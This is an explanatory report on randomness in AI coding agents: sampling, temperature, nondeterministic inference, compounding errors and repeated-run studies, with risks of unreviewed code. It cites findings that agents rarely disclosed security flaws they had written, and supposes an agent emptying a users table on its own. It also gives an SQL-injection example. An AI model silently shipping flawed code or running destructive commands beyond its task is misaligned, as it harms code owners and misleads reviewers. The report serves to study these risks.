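# Randomness in AI Coding Agents and the Risks of Unreviewed Generated Code

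## How a coding agent writes and runs code

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools for reading files, editing code and running commands. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the most widely used. A person types a request in ordinary language, and the agent then works alone, sometimes running dozens of commands and changing many files before it reports back. The model picks its words partly at random, including the words in its code and commands, so the same request can produce different results. The difference is usually trivial, such as a variable name or the order of two steps, but occasionally one run repairs a program and another deletes data that the program needs.

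When something goes wrong, the cause may be chance in that one run or an error that the model makes nearly every time. The difference matters to anyone who relies on an agent, because running it again and comparing the results protects reasonably well against chance errors but not against recurring ones.

### One request, from start to finish

Suppose a developer types "fix the failing login test". Anthropic describes an almost identical request in its Claude Code documentation, and the job takes four passes through the loop.

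The software around the model, called the scaffold, first assembles a long text called the context, which contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, and the developer's request. The model works in tokens, short pieces of text that each have a number in its vocabulary. A common word like "login" may be a single token, while a rarer name like "authTokenStore" probably takes several. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the next step for OpenAI's agent. The scaffold sends the context to the model, which produces new tokens one after another, choosing each by a weighted random draw called sampling. Software then turns the tokens back into text.

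Some of that text is a tool call, which names a tool and specifies what to do with it in a fixed format. Here the first call names the command line and gives the command `npm test`, which runs the project's tests. The model cannot run anything itself, so the scaffold picks out the call, executes the command on the developer's machine and adds the result, three failed tests, to the context. Then it sends the whole context back to the model.

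On the second pass the model reads two files, `auth.ts`, which holds the login code, and `auth.test.ts`, which holds its tests. On the third it edits `auth.ts` and runs the tests again, and all three pass. On the fourth it writes that the bug is fixed. This output contains no tool call, so the scaffold stops. A run is one such attempt, from the request to the end. The trajectory is the full record of a run, including the model's text, the tool calls and their results.

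The model makes many of the decisions in the loop, including whether the work is done. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* says that an ordinary run stops when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more information. A developer can limit the number of passes, but the limit applies whether or not the task is finished. A limit of two would have ended the login run before the edit.

Bolin explains that each new prompt in Codex begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a wrong guess the model makes on the second pass is still in its context on the thirtieth. When the context nears its maximum length, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. A developer's opening instruction not to touch the customer records, for example, could disappear. Anthropic advises keeping lasting rules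 in a project file, which the scaffold inserts with every request.

Every tool call passes through the scaffold, so a person can step in there. Claude Code can ask for approval before it uses a tool, accept file edits without asking, or skip permission prompts altogether. Anthropic tells users to reserve the last mode for containers and other isolated environments. If a person refuses a call, the model receives the refusal as the call's result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

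### What a passing test leaves open

The login test in this example is a functional test, which checks whether the program does what someone asked for. It might check that the program accepts the right password and rejects a wrong one, but a program can pass both checks and still let in someone who shouldn't have access.

Say the login code looks people up by pasting whatever they type into a database query:

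`SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'ana' AND password = 'tulip'`

Suppose someone types `ana' --` into the name box and leaves the password empty. The quotation mark closes the name early, and the two hyphens make the database ignore the rest of the line, including the password check. The database returns Ana's record, and the stranger is logged in as Ana. This attack is called SQL injection, after SQL, the language the query is written in. The usual fix is to send the typed text to the database separately from the command, so that the database never treats the text as part of the command.

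The flaw in the login code is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner did not intend. A security test tries one attack. For this flaw, it would submit `ana' --` and check that the login is refused. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* that a successful attack shows the program is vulnerable, but a failed one rules out only the attack that was tried.

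Two public lists give these flaws standard names. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues types of weakness, so SQL injection is CWE-89 wherever it occurs. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists individual vulnerabilities in particular products. For example, CVE-2023-34362 is an SQL injection vulnerability in the file-transfer program MOVEit that criminals exploited in 2023 to steal data from many organisations.

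### Commands act at once, programs wait

The login run had two sorts of effect. The agent ran commands on the developer's machine, and it left behind an edited file.

A command takes effect as soon as the scaffold executes it. `npm test` is normally harmless, but the model might attribute a test failure to stale records and issue a command that empties the users table. The records would be gone before anyone had read the trajectory. Each time the same request is run, the model's output is sampled again, with a new chance of the same accident. If such a command appeared in one run out of a thousand, a company with a thousand runs a day should expect about one a day on average, even after a day without any.

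The edited file is also a random sample. Sun and colleagues write this as y ~ A(R, t, p), where the code y is sampled from what agent A might write, given the repository R (the project's files), the task t and any extra instructions p. Once written, the code is an ordinary text file, as fixed as one a person typed. The developer can read it, test it and show it to a colleague before anyone uses it. If nobody checks it, any flaws remain. Suppose, as before, that one sample in a thousand has a security hole. Most projects that ask for a login page will get a sound one, but a project that gets the flawed version will expose all its users until someone finds and fixes the hole. An attacker doesn't have to depend on chance, because the hole is already in the code.

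The file type does not determine whether a person can review code before it runs. An agent often writes a short script and runs it a moment later, so nobody has a chance to check it, as with a command that runs immediately. An approval prompt, however, briefly pauses a command so that a person can refuse it.

A saved program also doesn't show how likely the model was to write it. A login page with an injection vulnerability looks the same whether the model always writes such vulnerabilities or rarely does. To find out, someone has to run the agent on the same task again. If fifty new attempts all contain the vulnerability, the model tends to produce it, but if only three do, the first result was unlucky. Sun and colleagues had their agents do each task several times for this reason.

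### What counts as review

Code is unreviewed if someone runs or ships it before a person or program other than its author has examined it. The reviewer must read the code itself and be able to stop it from being run or shipped. A colleague who reads the changed lines before release has reviewed them, and so has a second model or a scanning program that does the same job, even if it does it badly. Some common cases are less clear.

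An agent often rereads its own work before it finishes, but code is still unreviewed if only the model that wrote it has read it, even in a fresh session. Sun and colleagues collected cases in which agents had written a known memory-safety flaw into real C and C++ projects. When asked to review their own code for bugs, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. They had rarely mentioned it in the messages that originally accompanied the code. Claude Opus 5.5 had warned of the flaw in 11.8% of its cases, Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, and the other three agents in none.

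Code that has passed its tests is still unreviewed if nobody has read it. A test runs the code and compares the outcome with one that somebody thought of in advance, so it can miss flaws that nobody anticipated. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 186 programming tasks from open-source projects. In each case, human programmers had written a feature that passed its functional tests and later proved to be vulnerable. The security tests are drawn from the changes that repaired the flaws, so they came after the flaws were discovered. On average, a task has about 67 functional tests and 3.5 security tests. People wrote all of these vulnerable features, so the problem is much older than coding agents. When an agent writes the code, it may also have written the tests.

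An approved change counts as reviewed only if the colleague who approved it opened the code, but a glance is enough. This standard is generous because a project's records show that somebody clicked "approve" but rarely show how long they spent reading first. Measuring how closely people read takes experiments, and the share of code with an approval is best treated as an upper limit on the share that someone read carefully.

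### Vibe coding, and how much code agents write

In February 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the name "vibe coding" to the practice of not reading the code at all. He wrote in a post on X, "I 'Accept All' always, I don't read the diffs anymore" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A diff is the list of lines that a change adds and removes. When an error message appeared, Karpathy pasted it back to the model without comment, and that usually fixed the error.

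The meaning of "vibe coding" has since broadened. Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, keeps the strict sense of building software by prompting a model and trying out the result without looking at any of the code, and recommends it mainly for disposable programs with few users. Zhao and colleagues use the term much more broadly, for work with "minimal review". In this report, it means accepting generated code with little or no reading. Unreviewed code is a different category, which includes plenty of code that no one would call vibe coding, such as a professional's change that passes its tests and goes live unread.

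Coding agents are now widely used. JetBrains, which makes programming tools and sells its own coding agent, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 68% used coding agents at work every day and 90% used them at least once a week. JetBrains also asked developers what share of their code from the past month had been written entirely by agents. The average answer was about 47%, according to JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), and about 22% of developers gave a figure above 80%.

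The 47% is rough because it rests on developers' own estimates, which they gave in broad bands. The averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and hand-written code add up to about 112%. The figure is also an average over developers, so someone who produces ten times as much code as a colleague counts the same. In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *Cloud Next '26* that 75% of the company's new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. Part of that 75% presumably came from simpler tools that complete a line or a function as the programmer types, since Pichai described Google as only then shifting to fully agentic work. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, distinguish code produced entirely by AI from code that mixes AI and human edits, but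 consider it difficult, if not impossible, to tell the two apart accurately in real projects.

GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, counts pull requests, which are proposed changes that wait for someone to accept, or "merge", them into a project. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, or 110 million, began with a draft by an agent, up from 17% in March. The count covers only agents that GitHub can detect, so the true share is probably higher, and it measures proposals, not lines of code. Projects merged 90% of September's agent-assisted pull requests within two weeks, compared with about 86% of the rest, according to a Japanese trade-press account, @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*.

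On GitHub, a developer who asks an agent for a change can merge the resulting pull request without anyone having opened it, unless the project's owner has turned on a rule requiring someone's approval. Rojas takes some comfort in the fact that an agent's pull request goes through the same review and merge process as any other, but that process doesn't have to include a review.

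## Theory: where the randomness comes from and how it grows

### Scores, temperature and the weighted draw

Before each new token, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. Software then turns them into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

`p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + exp(z_2 / T) + ... + exp(z_n / T)]`

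Here z_i is the score of token i, n is the size of the vocabulary, T is the temperature, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the agent in the login example has just seen three failed tests, and only two next steps are possible, "inspect" with a score of 2 and "delete" with a score of -3. At temperature 1, exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(-3) about 0.05, so "delete" has a probability of 0.05 / 7.44, or about 0.7%. Temperature 2 halves both scores, which narrows the gap between them and raises the probability of "delete" to 7.6%. Temperature 0.5 doubles the scores and lowers it to 0.005%. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

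Temperature never changes which token ranks first. If the model had given "delete" the score of 2 and "inspect" the score of -3, "delete" would have a probability of 99.3% at temperature 1 and 99.995% at temperature 0.5, and greedy decoding would pick it every time. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces unlikely mistakes but makes likely ones more certain.

Setting the temperature to 0 can also make a model perform worse. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested coding agents on 500 real software problems, ten times in each configuration. With one scaffold, the open model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. For a stronger model, Mistral's Devstral 2, temperature made no significant difference.

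Another common setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens before the draw. The software goes down the list from the most probable token, adding up probabilities until the total reaches p, and discards the remaining tokens. In an example from Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so a top-p of 0.5 keeps A and B and discards C. In the login example at temperature 1, a top-p of 0.95 would rule out "delete", because "inspect" alone has a probability above 95%.

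Top-p can still let rare disasters through, because it looks at one token at a time and most commands take several. Suppose a harmful command has ten tokens, each with a 50% chance given the tokens before it. The whole command has a probability of about 1 in 1,000, but top-p at 0.95 would let every one of its tokens through.

Users of many current models can't change these settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that developers must leave out temperature, top-p and top-k (which keeps only the k most probable tokens), and that some values cause an error. Google (2026) deprecated the same three settings in July 2026, meaning it advises against using them and may withdraw them. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite already ignore any values developers send, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Moonshot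 AI, a Chinese developer, has fixed temperature and top-p for its Kimi K2.6 model.

OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page warns that support for settings can differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer reported that trying a temperature of 0.1 with a GPT-5 model produced an error message saying that only the default of 1 was allowed. GPT-5.2 does accept temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is set to "none", according to a table that another user compiled in the thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix*.

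Users can still set the temperature of some other models. Bjarnason and colleagues could set Devstral 2 to temperature 0 through Mistral's hosted service, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can pick any value.

### Why temperature 0 still gives different answers

With no draw, the same input ought to give the same output. Often it doesn't, and the reason is the way computers add.

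A computer stores most fractions only approximately and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In the arithmetic most programming languages use, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, Horace He took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals.

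Language models usually work with much coarser numbers than these. BF16, a common format, uses 16 bits per number but only 7 of them for the digits, compared with 23 in the 32-bit format FP32. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which BF16 stores as exactly 1.

The same additions in the same order always round the same way, so rounding can make identical requests give different results only if something changes the order. Thinking Machines Lab disputes the popular explanation that the order changes because a graphics chip (GPU) spreads the work over many cores, which finish in an unpredictable order. Yuan and colleagues partly use this explanation. The lab found that generating text normally involves no operation that depends on which core finishes first. When it multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU,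 the results matched to the last bit.

The Lab traces most of the variation to other people's requests. A server processes many requests together in a batch because that is much faster. If the batch is large, each core can add up a whole sum by itself. If it is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each long sum among several cores and combines their partial totals. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. The same batch would always produce the same outputs, but a user can't see or control who else is using the server, so in effect the answer depends partly on how busy it is.

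The experiments favour the Lab's explanation. When the Lab replaced the relevant operations with ones that don't depend on batch size, the variation disappeared. Yuan and colleagues' measurements are compatible with this explanation, because the team deliberately changed the batch size, number of GPUs and type of GPU, all of which can alter the order of the sums.

A tiny rounding difference changes the output only if two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model answered the same question twice at temperature 0. In one answer, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so the model wrote "know". In the other, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model wrote "have". Most near ties like this are harmless in themselves. Rounding is unlikely to swap "inspect" and "delete", whose scores are 5 apart.

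At higher temperatures, rounding differences can change an agent's action even if the random seed, the number that starts the computer's sequence of random draws, is fixed. Suppose the software picks "inspect" whenever the draw is below the probability of "inspect", and two runs with the same seed both draw 0.9932. If rounding puts that probability at 0.9933 in the first run and 0.9931 in the second, the agent inspects in the first and deletes in the second.

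### How much the output varies

Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers split again at other points where the top tokens were almost equally likely.

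Yuan and colleagues tested four smaller models on mathematics and programming problems, also with greedy decoding, in 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The most striking result came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems. In BF16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. The length of its answers to the same question typically varied by about 9,000 tokens.

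Nine points on 30 problems is fewer than three problems, though, and accuracy varied much less on larger tests. On MATH500, more than 90% of the same model's answers diverged at some point, yet its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1 point. On the easier programming problems, the standard deviation was 1.7 points, even though answer length varied by thousands of tokens. Far fewer answers therefore changed from right to wrong than changed in wording.

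Repeatability also depends on the model and how its provider runs it. Jacopin (2026), in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, repeatedly asked a range of models to write the same data structure, a kind of priority queue, at temperature 0. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 produced identical code every time. Mistral Medium produced 50 different programs in 50 runs, and 30% to 64% of Claude Opus 4.6's outputs were identical, depending on the experiment. These models are no longer the newest, and one short task is weak evidence of how an agent behaves over a long session. Still, temperature 0 clearly does not provide the same repeatability across providers.

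### What it costs to remove the variation

The most direct remedy is to make the computations batch-invariant, so that they give the same result at any batch size. For each kind of sum, the software adds the numbers in the same order however many requests arrive. Suppose the model has to combine information from 1,000 earlier tokens. Ordinary software might split the sum into four pieces of 250 when four cores are free, and into a different number of pieces when more or fewer are free. Thinking Machines Lab instead fixes the size of the pieces, at 256 in its example, so the sum always has three pieces of 256 and one of 232, even if that leaves some cores idle.

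With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the deterministic software was slower. A batch of 1,000 short requests to a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after some improvement, about 60% longer than the standard. Matrix multiplication, which makes up much of the work, lost only about 20% of its speed. The Lab had put little effort into optimising the code, so a careful implementation would probably be faster.

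Another option is to use more precise numbers. Yuan and colleagues found that only 2.2% of answers on MATH500 diverged in FP32, because smaller rounding errors rarely change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. But FP32 takes about twice the memory and twice the time of BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It used 34% less memory than using FP32 throughout and kept divergence below 3.4%. Higher precision only makes divergence rare, whereas adding numbers in a fixed order eliminates it, at least on one type of chip.

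The batch-invariant method can still give different results on different chips. ReproFuse, the method in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), addresses this by restricting the chip to multiply-and-add operations that follow a common rounding standard. In principle, a developer could then reproduce a result on a different generation of hardware.

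People who run their own models can already get deterministic output. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode in the open-source server SGLang that builds on the Lab's work. Deterministic output is harder to get from the large hosted services. Google announced no such mode in its Gemini changelog between December 2025 and October 2026, and Anthropic lists none among the baseline settings for its newest models. A provider that sells capacity by the token has a reason not to slow every request for the few customers who need exact repeats.

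### How one token changes the rest

A near-tie between "know" and "have" would hardly matter if it ended there. But the model computes each token's probabilities from all the text so far, including its own. The probability of a whole output is therefore a chain:

`P(output) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × ...`

The bar means "given". Once token 2 differs between two runs, every later factor in the chain differs too. Usually the runs still reach much the same result. Sometimes the new wording leads to a different first command, which returns a different result, and that result becomes part of the context for everything after it. In one case that Bjarnason and colleagues traced, two runs at temperature 0 split over a few words of reasoning, and only one went on to fix a fault in the web framework Django.

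Lowering the temperature delays the split but doesn't prevent it. For DeepSWE-preview, the median pair of runs diverged at token 5 at temperature 1 and at token 56 at temperature 0. A coding agent's run typically contains thousands of tokens, so nearly all the work happens after the split in either case.

This is also how a harmless tie can lead to a harmful command. Early in the run, rounding might decide whether the agent looks first at the login code or the database. If it starts with the database and spends twenty steps reading about stale records, it may then score "delete" quite highly. The rounding itself could not have lifted "delete" over "inspect" if their scores were 5 apart.

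The agent's environment also varies between runs, and making the model's arithmetic deterministic doesn't prevent this. A test that normally takes nine seconds may exceed a ten-second limit on a busy machine, and the agent will then look for a bug in correct code. A website may respond during one run and time out during the next. A colleague may have changed a file since yesterday, or the previous run may have left a half-finished edit. If the project doesn't fix the versions of its libraries, a new installation may include a newer version that behaves differently. Each of these changes the model's input by putting different text into its context.

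### Many steps and many runs

A long enough run is unreliable even when each step is very reliable. If each step succeeds with probability r and the run needs all n steps to succeed, the run succeeds with probability r^n. At 99% per step, a 100-step run succeeds only about 37% of the time.

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
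| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Suppose the login agent faces the choice between "inspect" and "delete" 100 times, always with the same scores. By the same arithmetic, the probability that it deletes something at least once is 49% at temperature 1 and about 0.5% at temperature 0.5.

A similar formula gives the chance of a rare event over many runs. If an accident has probability q in each run, the chance of at least one in N runs is 1 - (1 - q)^N. If q is 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one accident in 1,000 runs is about 63%. People often expect this chance to be near 100%, or treat 1 in 1,000 as too small to worry about.

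Testing for such accidents takes more runs than most people would guess. An agent with a 1% accident rate would get through 300 trial runs without an accident about 5% of the time. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, the same assurance takes about 3,000 runs without an accident. A developer who has used an agent for a month without trouble can infer that its accident rate isn't very high, but can't infer much about how many accidents a large company will see in a day.

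Both formulas assume that steps or runs are independent and have the same odds each time. For steps, this is slightly stronger than necessary, because r^n is exact as long as each step has probability r of succeeding *given that all the earlier ones succeeded*. The assumption that a single failed step ruins the run is less realistic. Agents often make a mistake, see a test fail and fix the problem, so 37% is too pessimistic for errors of that kind. It fits much better when a step can't be undone, such as emptying a database that has no backup. The formula also doesn't account for a wrong guess staying in the context and leading to more mistakes.

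### Shared errors

Independence also fails across runs, and this matters more. Two models could both delete data in 1 run out of 1,000 on average but differ in where those failures occur. An erratic model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deleting data on every request, while a model with a blind spot always deletes data on one request in 1,000 and never on the others.

A company that sends 1,000 different requests, chosen at random, can't tell the models apart, because each has a 63% chance of causing at least one deletion. If the company instead sends the same request 1,000 times, the erratic model still has a 63% chance of causing at least one deletion, while the model with the blind spot will almost certainly cause none. But there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the company has picked the bad request, and then all 1,000 runs delete the data.

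The difference has a simple expression. Let q be the chance of a fault on a particular request, which may vary from one request to the next. Two runs of the same request will both contain the fault with a probability equal to the average of q², and

`average of q² = (average of q)² + variance of q`

If every request carries the same risk, the variance is zero and the chance of a double fault is one in a million. For the model with the blind spot, that chance is one in a thousand. The variance is the part of the risk that comes from the request itself, and repeating the request can't remove it.

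Real agents fall between these extremes. Bjarnason and colleagues report that DeepSWE-preview, with the scaffold used in its training, solved a problem on a single attempt 34.4% of the time (pass@1). If every problem had the same odds and every run were independent, at least one of five attempts would succeed 88% of the time, and all five would succeed 0.5% of the time. The actual figures were 52.9% (pass@5) and 15.5% (pass^5). The agent failed all five attempts on about 47% of problems, solved about 16% every time, and succeeded on some runs but not others for the remaining 37%.

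These numbers measure ordinary success on one benchmark, for a model well behind today's best, and the split could look very different for security flaws or destructive commands. Still, they show that the simple formula can be badly misleading. Applied to the 34.4%, it predicts that five attempts would solve almost every problem.

Checking by repetition has the same problem. If a fault turns up at random in 10% of runs, all three of a set of runs will contain it only 0.1% of the time, so when at least one has the fault, comparing them will nearly always show a disagreement worth investigating. If the fault instead comes from a blind spot covering 10% of requests, all three runs will agree on the faulty code 10% of the time, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Since many companies use the same few models, a blind spot can put the same flaw into thousands of unrelated projects.

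### Would deterministic output solve the problem?

Exact replay would solve part of the problem, because a fault that appears every time is much easier to find than an intermittent one. Suppose an agent empties the users table and the developer can replay the run exactly, with the same model, files and tool replies. The developer can then add an instruction, run it again and see whether the deletion goes away, without wondering whether the second run was just luckier. The scaffold's maintainer can also keep the case as a permanent test.

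But repeatable output can still be wrong. In Jacopin's experiments, about 94% of Claude 3 Haiku's outputs at temperature 0 were identical, yet none of the programs it wrote for the priority queue in Rust compiled. Claude Opus 4.6 was far less consistent, producing six versions of the Rust program in ten runs, but all ten runs passed all 28 tests. Variation did hurt Mistral Medium, whose 50 Rust programs were all different and compiled only 31 times. Making the model deterministic would have given the user the same program every time, but that program might not have compiled.

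Determinism also applies only to an exact input. "Fix the failing login test" and "please fix the failing login test" mean the same thing, but they are different token sequences and produce different scores at every step, so changing the wording is effectively a new draw. Bjarnason and colleagues cite earlier research in which changes to spacing, punctuation or capitalization shifted models' performance substantially. An agent's context also includes file contents, tool results and often the date, so two developers will rarely send the same context even if they type the same words.

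If 1 in 1,000 phrasings of a request leads a deterministic agent to delete data, and 1,000 developers each phrase the request their own way, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them loses data. The chance would be the same if the agent sampled its output randomly and deleted data 1 time in 1,000.

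## Repeated-run experiments: the same agent on the same task

Researchers give an agent the same task several times and compare the runs to distinguish chance failures from recurring errors. The text of the code almost always differs between runs, and the agent often opens different files or runs different commands. But for most tasks, the outcome (usually whether the tests pass) is the same every time.

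In 2023, Ouyang and colleagues found that identical requests to ChatGPT produced different programs with different results, an early example that Jarmak (2026) cites in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. Later experiments repeat whole agent runs, in which the agent runs commands and makes edits.

### Sixty thousand runs

Bjarnason and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The agent receives an issue's description and the project's files, and automated tests check whether its change works. The team combined three open-weight models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral 2) with two scaffolds, and ran each combination at temperature 0 and at the temperature the model's developer suggests. Each of the 12 configurations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 trajectories.

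The best and worst of each configuration's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored between 21.4% and 26.4% with the R2E-Gym scaffold. Standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. Setting the temperature to 0 (greedy decoding) left the standard deviation unchanged for two of the six combinations of model and scaffold and raised it for the other four. Ten runs are too few to show that greedy decoding makes scores vary more, but there is no sign that it makes them vary less.

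This matters when choosing an agent from a leaderboard, because most published scores come from one run per task. With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, two identical agents would score at least 2 points apart about a third of the time. The choice of scaffold still affected scores much more than chance did. Devstral 2 averaged 63.5% with nano-agent, a minimal scaffold that the team wrote, and 34.9% with R2E-Gym.

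### Wording, route and outcome

One pair of runs shows how a difference in wording can grow. Django's Paginator class splits a long list into pages, and the task was to let a program loop over the pages directly. Qwen3-32B attempted the task twice at temperature 0 and wrote the same first 93 tokens both times. At token 94, one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code".

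In the first run, the agent correctly guessed which file held the class and searched only there, but it inserted the new method in the wrong place. This broke the file's syntax, and the task failed. In the second run, the agent searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code, put the method in the right place and passed.

Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite results to the split at token 94. They may be right, but one pair of runs can't establish this, because the first run could have searched one file and still placed the method correctly. A proper test would restart the agent many times from each version of token 94 and compare success rates. The team did establish that runs split early, typically within the first 1% of the trajectory.

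*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found much the same in agents that call tools through fixed formats. About 60% of the differences in behaviour began in the first two steps. Even when the agents called the same tools in the same order, their written answers matched exactly less than 5% of the time. Ambiguous requests made the details of the tool calls 28% less consistent, a stronger effect than the choice of model, so clearer requests would probably reduce the variation.

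Much of the variation in wording is harmless. The six versions of the Rust program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for Jacopin differed only in variable names, comments and the arrangement of the code.

Routes vary less when steps are compared by purpose instead of by exact command, since two runs can use different search commands and still go about the job in the same way. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, labelled each step by its purpose: finding the relevant code, reproducing the bug, patching it or checking the patch. They compared pairs of independent runs up to the point where their system first intervened in one of them. The similarity was often between 0.8 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

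*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) measured several kinds of consistency. Four models each attempted 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks five times, at temperature 0.5. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's step count varied the least from run to run, but its code changes varied the most. It also had the highest success rate, at 65% of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's step count varied far more, its code changes varied the least, and it succeeded in 50% of runs. Across all four models, variation in step count had almost no correlation with variation in commands or code. An agent that is consistent on one measure may be erratic on another, and neither measure shows whether its work is correct.

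Disagreement between runs can still be a useful warning that an answer is wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) studied agents that answer questions by searching and reasoning in steps. Given one question an agent got wrong and one it got right, disagreement between runs correctly identified the one it got wrong 65% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. Using the models' stated confidence instead worked 48% to 55% of the time, which is close to guessing. Taking the majority answer improved accuracy by at most 2 points, so repeated runs were more useful for finding answers to check than for correcting them. Disagreement can't reveal an error that appears in every run.

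### Two ways to count success

A single success rate can't distinguish an agent that solves half its tasks every time from one that solves every task half the time. Researchers use two further measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent has solved a task in c of m runs, the estimates are

`pass@k = 1 - C(m - c, k) / C(m, k)`

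`pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)`

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

Suppose an agent solves a task in 7 of 10 runs, and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose a group of three runs from the ten. Only one of these groups has no success, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%. All three runs succeed in 35 of the groups, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%. The same ten runs can therefore make the agent look nearly perfect or quite unreliable, depending on which metric is reported.

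A developer with good tests can run the agent three times and keep a version that works, so pass@3 is the relevant figure. But if the agent changes a live system on every run, the owner can't discard a failed attempt, and pass^3 is closer to what they will experience.

Devstral 2 with nano-agent had a single-run success rate of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, all well above DeepSWE-preview's 34.4%, 52.9% and 15.5%. With R2E-Gym at temperature 0, Devstral 2 solved 35.4% of tasks in a single run but about 60% within five. So the model could solve many of these tasks with R2E-Gym, the weaker scaffold, but not reliably.

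Newer models fail less often. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, five times on 50 tasks that involve operating a desktop computer. Its score, which includes partial credit, averaged 90.8%, give or take 1.8 points. With an average that high, few runs can have gone badly, although the average doesn't show whether the same tasks went wrong each time. The tasks involved little programming, so a coding agent might behave differently.

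### How a stable total hides unstable tasks

The total score usually moves much less than the individual results. If task i has probability p_i of success and the runs are independent, then

`variance of the number solved = sum of p_i × (1 - p_i)`

A task that an agent always or never solves adds nothing to this sum, while a task with even odds adds the most, 0.25. Devstral 2's figures with nano-agent imply that about 27% of the 500 tasks, or 135, had mixed results over five runs. If each of those were a coin toss, the number solved would have a standard deviation of about 5.8 tasks, or 1.2 percentage points. The measured standard deviation was 1.1 points. The total varied little between runs because lucky and unlucky results mostly cancelled out.

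*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports the same pattern for a small coding agent that attempted 128 tasks eight times each. The agent never solved 83 tasks, always solved 10 and had mixed results on 35. With four attempts per task, the standard deviation of its score was about 1 percentage point, compared with the 1.75 points expected if every attempt had the same 19.5% chance of success.

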